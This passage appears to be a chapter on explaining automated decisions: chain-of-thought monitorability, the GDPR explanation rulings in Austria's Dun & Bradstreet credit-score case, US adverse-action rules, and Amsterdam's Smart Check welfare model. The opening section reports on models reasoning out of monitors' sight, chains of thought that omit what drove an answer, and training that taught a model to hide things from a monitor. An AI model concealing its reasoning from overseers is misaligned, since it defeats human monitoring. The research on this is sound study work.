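Chains of thought are most informative when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, because then at least some of the steps have to contribute to the answer. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

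*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI found that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside researchers had already noticed in September that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text.

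OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Other parts of training can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

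If they are right, the problem is hard to avoid, because better pretraining is one of the main ways to make models more capable. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. Better-pretrained models also tend to differ in other ways, such as size, so a correlation across models doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from pretraining.

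Training can also make chains of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its answer. This helped all three models tested whose chains had become less informative, for example because earlier training had shortened them or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. It also made the chains of ordinary models more relevant to their answers. But a chain can predict an answer without describing everything that caused it, so this reward doesn't guarantee that the model would mention a hint.

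As models show less of their reasoning, readers find it harder to tell a chain of thought from reasons given afterwards. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything out can also write steps that play no part in its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could already solve 36 + 59 without writing any steps, and GPT-6 Astra may be able to do the same with much harder problems.

### What a user can infer

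Users can treat a model's stated reasons as an argument and check whether it holds up. Carrying the 1 confirms that 36 + 59 is 95, even though the model didn't add the numbers that way. Radiologists may have benefited from GPT-4's step-by-step reasons in the same way. This works only for people who can judge the argument, because models also write fluent reasons for false claims.

An explanation is better evidence about the influences it mentions than about those it leaves out. If a model writes that a patient's chest pain affected its answer, the pain probably did, although GPT-5.2's principle about active measures is a reason not to rely on this. The user can't conclude that a colleague's remark had no effect just because the model doesn't mention it. In Young's tests, about three in ten chains of thought failed to acknowledge the hint that had changed the answer, and final answers acknowledged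 it much less often.

When the stakes justify the effort, users can run a small experiment. A manager who worries that her colleague's remark lowered April's rank can delete the remark and ask again. She should use a new conversation, because models tend to stick to answers attributed to them earlier in the conversation. She should also repeat both versions a few times, because the ranking may change by chance. She would learn more about the remark's influence from the results than from any explanation the model could write.

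April can't do this, because she has no access to the model or to what the manager typed.

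## A phone contract refused because of a credit score

People who can't test a model themselves depend on whoever runs it for an explanation. In the European Union they can demand one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on how organisations use personal data. An Austrian woman did so after a phone company refused her a cheap contract because of her credit score. More than five years after a court first ruled in her favour, judges were still working out what the explanation had to contain.

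### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified only as CK in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. The company said her credit standing was too low, according to an automated assessment by a separate company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B).

The phone company was the operator, D&B made the score, and CK was the decision subject. The phone company refused her but probably didn't know how the score had been calculated, while D&B, which knew the method, hadn't made the decision.

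CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but it argued that the rest of its method was a trade secret. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK couldn't tell from this information how D&B had arrived at the score. It gave the company two weeks to explain the logic or justify its refusal.

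D&B sent CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the company comply, but in January 2020 the city replied that D&B had already told her enough. She then sued the city in Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022), which found that the city was not entitled to reopen a binding judgment.

The Vienna court also noticed that D&B said CK had an especially good rating, yet the phone company had concluded from her rating that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court thought it highly likely that D&B's information was false.

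An Austrian enforcement order has to state exactly what a company must do, so the court asked a university professor what a proper explanation would include. The professor wanted D&B to disclose the facts about CK that it had used, the formula, the number it had assigned to each fact, and how much each fact would have had to differ to receive a different number. To let CK check this, D&B would also have to list at least 100 assessments of other people made with the same method and fully document at least 25 of them. If the formula didn't reproduce their scores, an expert would get access to D&B's systems.

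In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR really requires so much.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

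Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such a decision exists and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these articles. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides the interpretation of the law but creates no rights by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions, and other scholars disagreed.

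D&B could also tell CK that it only supplied a number and that the phone company made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this argument in December 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a German case about SCHUFA, a large credit agency. SCHUFA's algorithms produced the score, but SCHUFA did not decide whether to grant the credit. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract.

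The SCHUFA ruling puts the duty to explain on the credit agency, which knows how the score is calculated. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to explain because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

The same reasoning might help April, whose hospital used software to rank applicants. A manager chose whom to interview, so the decision was not automated in the ordinary sense. But if the manager followed the ranking closely, a court might well treat the ranking as the decision. April would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) if the manager weighed the ranking against other evidence, although it might still have kept her from getting an interview.

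### What the Court required

In February 2025, the Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision process works and of its result. Even if the calculation is complex, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

The Court based this mainly on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. This is also why sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people in CK's position couldn't find a mistake in either. The ruling doesn't stop a company from adding the formula to a readable explanation, and a rule as short as the one Ben's bank used to refuse him a loan could probably serve as the explanation.

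The Court added that the Vienna court could accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. But the Court left that decision to the Vienna court, and CK would not learn from one counterfactual what other data D&B had used. D&B would be safer also listing the data it used.

Before the judgment, the Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, gave his opinion. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, agreed that D&B didn't have to reveal its algorithm but wanted CK to be able to check what the company told her. The table compares his proposal with the expert's and with the ruling.

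| | Expert in Vienna | Advocate General | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of each factor | Exact numbers | A description | Not specified |
| Formula | Yes | Not required | Not sufficient if complex |
| Other people's assessments | At least 25 in full | Anonymous examples could help | Protected data go to an authority or court |
| CK can check the explanation | Yes | Yes | Not stated as a requirement |

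The last row shows the weak point of the judgment. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the person affected by a decision can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. The Court noted that Article 15 separately entitles people to check their personal data. This would let CK discover that D&B had her address wrong, but not that it had given her address far more weight than it admitted.

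CK had reason to doubt D&B's account only because it described a good rating and she had been refused. A plausible account of a bad rating would have been much harder to question. The expert's comparison cases would have tested the account, since an invented formula would be unlikely to reproduce the scores of 25 other people. The Court said that D&B must explain any difference between the rating it had reported and the one behind the refusal.

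### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that this general exclusion breaches the GDPR, which requires weighing the person's interests against the company's in each case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

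This allows someone with more expertise than CK to examine the method. But as the Vienna court had pointed out in advance, CK may be unable to identify the mistake that would win her case if the judge sees the formula and she doesn't. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since companies don't have to disclose their algorithms anyway. But he reached that view by assuming that an ordinary person can't understand an algorithm, and people who contest decisions often have lawyers or experts who can.

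In a similar Austrian case, the Federal Administrative Court ruled against a credit agency in May 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency claimed a trade secret but never said which information was secret, and didn't hand it over when the court asked. It also said it held no specific scores for the person who complained, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent other companies two, both indicating very good creditworthiness. More than six years after the original complaint, the court gave the agency four weeks to explain its method.

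### Finding out that there was a decision

The phone company didn't need an explanation of CK's score. It could judge D&B's scores by checking how many of its high-scoring customers paid their bills. CK had only her own refusal to judge by. First, someone had to tell her that a score had played a part and who had produced it.

People don't always get this. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority decided a complaint about KSV1870, a credit agency that had scored a consumer applying for an energy contract. In the decision, which the privacy group noyb (2025) published, the authority found that the agency had never told the applicant that an automated decision was taking place and had not properly answered the applicant's requests for information. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority banned the agency from scoring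 this person for automated decisions without consent.

A ruling from June 2026 makes notice even more important. A mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019, and the customer later asked the credit agency to explain its logic. A lower court ordered the agency to do so, because companies like this one could automatically refuse to let people with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision.

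The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, sided with the agency and overturned the lower court's judgment. It held that the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision that significantly affected the person, not just the possibility of one. The lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

This reading is reasonable because the right is about decisions, and it would be odd to make an agency explain a refusal that never happened. But it puts people in a difficult position, because Article 15(1)(h) is partly supposed to let them find out whether an automated decision was made. The shop knows whether it refused the customer automatically, while the customer may only remember not being able to pay by invoice.

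A German court has made part of this easier to prove. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) held that if a company pays for a score, courts should presume that the score strongly influenced its decision unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption only concerns how much a score influenced a decision, so courts could adopt it and still require people like the mail-order customer to prove that there was a decision at all, as the Austrian court did.

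Blasek (2025) describes the usual experience in Germany as a circle. The bank refuses a loan because of a score but can't say anything about the score, and the agency replies with general information about how it calculates scores. Including the agency's name and the score in each refusal would solve part of this problem with little effort.

### Grounds for contesting a score

Once CK knows about the score, she can contest it for several reasons, and each requires different information. If D&B had a wrong fact about her, she needs only a copy of her data to find it. If D&B used a fact it shouldn't have, she needs a list of the facts that counted. If D&B misapplied its own method, she needs the method, or an authority that will check for her.

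Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that a general description of how scoring works would probably be insufficient. Agencies have to explain the individual case, and those that don't may face fines.

Even a successful challenge may not get CK a phone contract, because D&B can correct her score but can't make the phone company accept her. For a complete remedy, the phone company would also have to reconsider her application using the corrected score. The company therefore still matters to CK, even though the SCHUFA ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency.

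### Counterfactuals and what people can change

If the score is correct, CK needs recourse, a way to get a better result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly for this reason. They argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it and change future ones, and that a counterfactual can do all three without revealing how the model works. Trade secrets are therefore less of an obstacle. Ben's case supports their argument, since a counterfactual about his debt would have shown him what to do.

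CK's case is less favourable. The Vienna expert gave her date of birth, address and sex as examples of facts that might go into her score. If these facts mattered, the counterfactuals would be that D&B would have rated her higher if she were older, lived somewhere else or were a man. She could move house, but that would be very expensive for the sake of a €10 contract, and she can't act on the other two. The counterfactual about her sex would still be valuable, because it would give her a strong reason to complain of discrimination. She would never see it if the company searched only for changes a customer can make.

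*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that even sensible-looking advice rests on assumptions about people's lives, such as that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. For example, a lender might tell an applicant to earn more. The obvious way to do that is to change jobs, but this resets the applicant's years with the same employer. If the model also counts those years, as it may, the applicant could follow the advice and get no closer to the loan.

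Another assumption is that the lender's data show which changes are easiest, but Vaassen noted that this differs from person to person. Changes also have effects outside the loan application. Someone who takes a second job to qualify may have less time to care for a parent, and the model does not account for that.

A lender could give better advice if it knew more about each applicant's circumstances. Barocas and colleagues point out that applicants would then have to reveal more of their private lives to the company that had just turned them down. It would also let the company decide what is realistic for each applicant. Offering several counterfactuals only partly avoids these problems, because the company still selects the options.

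These objections don't count much against using counterfactuals to contest a decision. A counterfactual only has to be true of the model to show that a score depends on sex, but it has to meet a much higher standard if someone is going to spend a year acting on it. Companies could reasonably provide counterfactuals for both purposes and label which is which, so that nobody mistakes a fact about the model for advice.

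### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender relied on a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. CK would have benefited from this kind of notice, which the company that refuses the applicant provides with the refusal.

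According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders don't have to say how a factor hurt the application. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Such a reason resembles a feature attribution without the numbers, and Ben would probably misread it in the same way.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified. Another is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, just as SHAP values change with the choice of reference applicants.

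In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms. Lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not complying, and they can't pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if it doesn't reflect the real reason. A regulator can easily withdraw such circulars, but lenders would still have to give accurate and specific reasons because the statute and the regulation require them.

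The American rules are better at notifying people of a decision than at helping them do something about it. The European right may give people a fuller explanation, because it covers the procedure as well as the main factors, but they usually have to ask for it and may have to go to court.

### Changes to the European rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill some of the gaps in the GDPR. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person is entitled to an explanation from the organisation. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. CK could have asked the phone company for an explanation instead of D&B, even if an employee had approved the refusal.

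The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may be less than the GDPR requires. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. A simple formula that gives several facts equal weight may also not count as AI.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now apply from December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It is debatable whether this also delays Article 86, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties but covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

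The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would make it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal kept the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, but a company might argue that someone like CK wants a phone contract, not data protection. Even a weak argument of this kind could add another round of litigation.

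Courts may also change the rules. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, discuss a further request to the Court of Justice about automated credit scoring and Article 22.

### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

Laws can change, so it matters whether people are owed explanations regardless of what the law says. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that they are. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so they can object to mistakes and hold someone responsible. She thinks this interest is important enough to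 justify a right to explanation, provided that institutions can respect that right without an unreasonable burden.

The argument explains what was wrong with CK's treatment even if her score was accurate. Because she didn't know what D&B had counted, she couldn't correct an error or prepare for her next application. The argument also supports telling people the rules in advance, which Article 15(1)(h) doesn't require for someone who has not yet applied.

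Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No Right to an Explanation* that people usually have no such right. One reason to doubt the right is that other safeguards might protect the same interests more cheaply. An authority that tests scoring systems for errors and discrimination could protect thousands of people who would never request an explanation or understand one. The Austrian cases give this some support, since it took courts, lawyers and a professor to establish that D&B's account was probably false.

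But testing by an authority doesn't replace explanations for people who need to plan. Vaassen's student, who hopes for a government job, would be no better able to plan if an inspector had certified the selection algorithm as fair. An inspector who checks a system's overall accuracy could also miss a wrong address in one person's file, which that person might notice at once.

A different objection is that a phone company isn't a government, so CK could have tried a competitor. This objection is less convincing for credit scores than for most products, because many companies may buy scores from the same agency, and changing phone companies doesn't help if the next one receives the same score.

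Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who use computers to govern people owe explanations to the community as a whole, so that it can judge whether they are using their power legitimately. On this view, the public might be entitled to know that credit agencies rate people by their age or address, even if no customer complains. CK would still need her own explanation to find out whether D&B had her address right.

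## Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applicants

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applicants for investigation. The model was inherently interpretable, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, and the city consulted welfare recipients about it and published a description. These steps made the model easier to read but did much less to help applicants understand or object to the screening. CK knew that a phone company had refused her, so she had a decision to contest. A welfare applicant selected for investigation may notice only that her payment is late and that an official wants her bank statements.

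### Fifteen facts and a threshold

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. During the investigation, she may be waiting for money she badly needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

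The city wanted Smart Check to replace caseworkers' first look at applications. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. Catching mistakes early can also help applicants, who have to repay any benefits they shouldn't have received. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

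Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including any earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnic background. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations to recognise applications that staff would consider worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

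The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each fact, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up. It then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example, an applicant called Eva gets 0.5 for having three addresses on file, 0.3 for earlier benefits and −0.4 for her low assets, and the rest of her file adds nothing. Her total of 0.4 converts to a score of 0.60, so the model flags her. If a single address counts for 0, having only one would have lowered her total to −0.1 and her score to 0.48, and the model would not have flagged her.

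Ben was wrong to subtract one bar from his SHAP chart, but the same subtraction works for Eva because her model adds up separate effects. It would fail only if the model also had terms for pairs of facts, which this type of model allows. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city chose the explainable model over more opaque alternatives and wanted it to show which data had led to each flag.

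### A council that objected

While the model was in development, the city asked the Participation Council for advice. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. In late 2021, the Smart Check team explained the model's purpose, its data and the tests for bias. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises the objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor for fraud. It also saw too little democratic control over the city's algorithms, and it thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. Its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

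The city removed age and some other facts from the model and carried on with the project. Its openresearch.amsterdam guidance on citizen participation recommends breaking an algorithm down into its data and variables, as the team did with Smart Check, to make it easier for people to discuss. This advice is sensible, but it can also be followed with an opaque model, which has a list of inputs too. The council needed only that list to object to year of birth.

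The objection to the whole project depended even less on reading the model. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" council member Anke van der Vliet told the journalists. Caseworkers already screened every application, and nobody could tell from the model's curves whether it would screen them better. The city could argue that the model would mean fewer needless investigations only by assuming that it would.

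### Biases that the curves didn't show

The city first tested the model on recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
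| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against people without Dutch citizenship. The last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the second row across groups because it wanted them to bear the burden of needless investigations equally.

Making groups equal on one measure can widen the gap between them on another. Suppose the model wrongly flags 15 of every 100 people in each of two groups, but flags 30 of every 100 overall in the first group and 50 in the second. Half of the flags are then wrong in the first group, compared with 30% in the second. Which kind of equality matters most is a political choice that people can't settle by reading the model.

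Reading the model wouldn't have revealed the bias either. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so it had no nationality curve. The bias must have come from other inputs that differed between the groups, and the curve for each might have looked reasonable. The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could have done just as easily with an opaque model.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for the other cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

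Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that such a correction could still leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and there are too many combinations to check them all.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

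The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

The city's research platform gives a more favourable account. In it, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may be compatible on bias. The pilot was small, so a 22% difference could partly be due to chance, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, said only that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination.

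The accounts conflict on accuracy. Lighthouse Reports is easier to believe because it published the figures behind its conclusion. But it got those figures from the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two over the same months.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

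Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, rightly points out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city knew about the caseworkers' bias because it had measured it for comparison with the model, and it could keep measuring it without a model.

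### What staff, auditors and applicants got

Because the model was readable, an investigator working for the city could see that Eva's addresses had raised her score and check them first. A developer on the city's staff could notice a curve that made no sense and remove it. These benefits depend on people using what they see, and in the experiment with New York flats, seeing a model's formula made people less likely to correct its obvious mistakes.

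The journalists also benefited, because with a copy of the model they could invent an applicant and see how each fact changed the score. But to find out whom the model had wronged, they needed the results for real applicants, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. So they wrote tests for the city to run on its own computers, and the city sent back totals for each group. This arrangement would also work for opaque models. Lighthouse Reports found it slow and had to trust the city's figures, but thinks it could become a template for auditing public algorithms.

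Applicants benefited from the model being easy to interpret only if someone passed the explanation on to them, which the city's safeguards didn't guarantee. One employee checked each application the model flagged, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. These steps protected applicants from an automatic refusal, but made it less likely that they could demand an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

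Eva also couldn't tell from her score what she was suspected of. The score meant that her application resembled earlier ones that staff had thought worth investigating. She might have made a mistake about her income or her housing, or made no mistake.

### Notice and reasons

Like CK, Eva needs to be told that a model screened her before she can ask for an explanation. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, about an earlier welfare model in a major European city, says that few of the people under investigation realised a system had scored them. The simplest remedy would be a sentence on the application form telling applicants that a model will screen them. This would also reach the people the model didn't flag, who would never receive a letter about an investigation.

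If the model flags Eva, the letter that opens the investigation should explain why. It could state that an algorithm selected her application, that her three addresses raised her score, and that an investigator now wants to know where she lives. She could reply that two of the addresses belonged to friends she stayed with while looking for a flat. The letter would also need to tell her how to correct a wrong fact and whom to contact if she objects.

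People might learn from such letters how to cheat. The risk is small for addresses, which come from the population register, and greater for assets that applicants report themselves. Eva would get the letter only after she had applied, so she couldn't use it to change that application, though she might warn others.

Eva wouldn't learn from even a perfect letter that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. Each woman would see only her own addresses and assets, and her own flag might look reasonable. Complaints are unlikely to reveal the pattern either, because a person who doesn't know how others fared has little reason to suspect discrimination. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024, counts 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how welfare staff had treated people. Since 2020, the city had recorded only four whose description included the word "discrimination".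 It didn't sort the complaints any further, so more of them may have been about discrimination.

Some explanations therefore have to be given to groups. Someone has to compare results across thousands of applications and tell women, parents or migrants what they found.

### What algorithm registers leave out

Governments increasingly try to inform the public through algorithm registers, which are online databases of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one, the Algorithm Register, in 2022. The national register contained 1,450 descriptions by June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025.

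It is hard to know how complete the Dutch government's algorithm register is. In Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024), a group of Dutch civil society organisations estimated that after two years the register covered only 2% of the government's high-impact algorithms, though this relies on a guess about how many there are. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (July 2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), also judged progress too slow and called for compulsory registration.

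The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, describes the model's purpose, the human steps and the kinds of data involved, such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It marks the model as out of use but omits the reason the city stopped, the results of the pilot, the full list of 15 facts and the threshold. It also has no instructions for applicants who want to object.

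The entry is misleading about how well the model worked. It was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, but still includes the claims that Smart Check chooses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The city wrote these claims before the pilot, which did not support them. Eva could learn from the entry that her housing had counted, but she would trust the score too much.

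This problem isn't specific to Amsterdam. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that the organisation using an algorithm usually writes the register entry and that nobody has to verify it. The paper also cites Cath and Jansen's criticism that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Amsterdam partly answered this criticism by registering Smart Check, but an entry for a sensitive system can still leave out the facts that made it controversial.

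*Algorithm Registers*, a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen based on 27 interviews and 33 policy documents, provides the fullest evidence on the users of registers. Oversight authorities and watchdog groups told her the entries were of limited use to them. Peljto and colleagues report that she also found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

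But Nieuwenhuizen found that writing a register entry made civil servants ask whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. A register can therefore improve how a city uses algorithms even if applicants never open it.

### Seeing and knowing

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that publishing information alone achieves little. It draws on Ananny and Crawford's criticism of the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works. It also uses an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it. The paper argues that transparency is meaningful only if it connects with people's lives, gives them some way to act, and is technically possible for an organisation to provide.

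Smart Check's entry does poorly by this standard. Eva would have to know that the register exists, find the right entry and work out what "investigation-worthy" means for her rent money. Even then, she would have no way to object.

A reasonable reply is that registers are mainly for intermediaries, the people and organisations that act on behalf of applicants. Most people don't read a company's accounts, but they benefit when auditors and journalists do. The national register lists citizens, advocates, the media and supervisors among its intended readers. In *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, the Dutch research institute Waag advises people who help clients with public services to look up the algorithm that affected a client. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers should be written for intermediaries if the aim is to hold governments to account.

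Under this reply, Eva has to do less, but the register has to give intermediaries more than a simple summary. The ones Nieuwenhuizen interviewed weren't getting that. In Amsterdam, the journalists obtained the code through a public records request and the Participation Council learned about the model from presentations, both with little help from the register.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much people who are better prepared than most applicants can learn from a register. Their eight participants, who were municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society organisations, tried to map how a Dutch city uses Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Avola's register entry covers the data, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure and the relevant laws.

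By combining what they knew, the participants identified dangers they couldn't have found from the entry alone, including wrongful denials of benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. The study is small, covers one system and included no welfare recipients. But it suggests that intermediaries need to talk to the staff who run a system as well as read about it, even when the system only follows written rules.

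Intermediaries also need some power over the outcome. The Participation Council understood Smart Check well enough to get age removed, but it could only advise, and the city started the pilot a year after the Participation Council had asked it to stop. The elected city council learned of the project the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a member, felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked. De Troya and colleagues note that Dutch municipal ombudsmen are in a stronger position because cities have to cooperate with their investigations.

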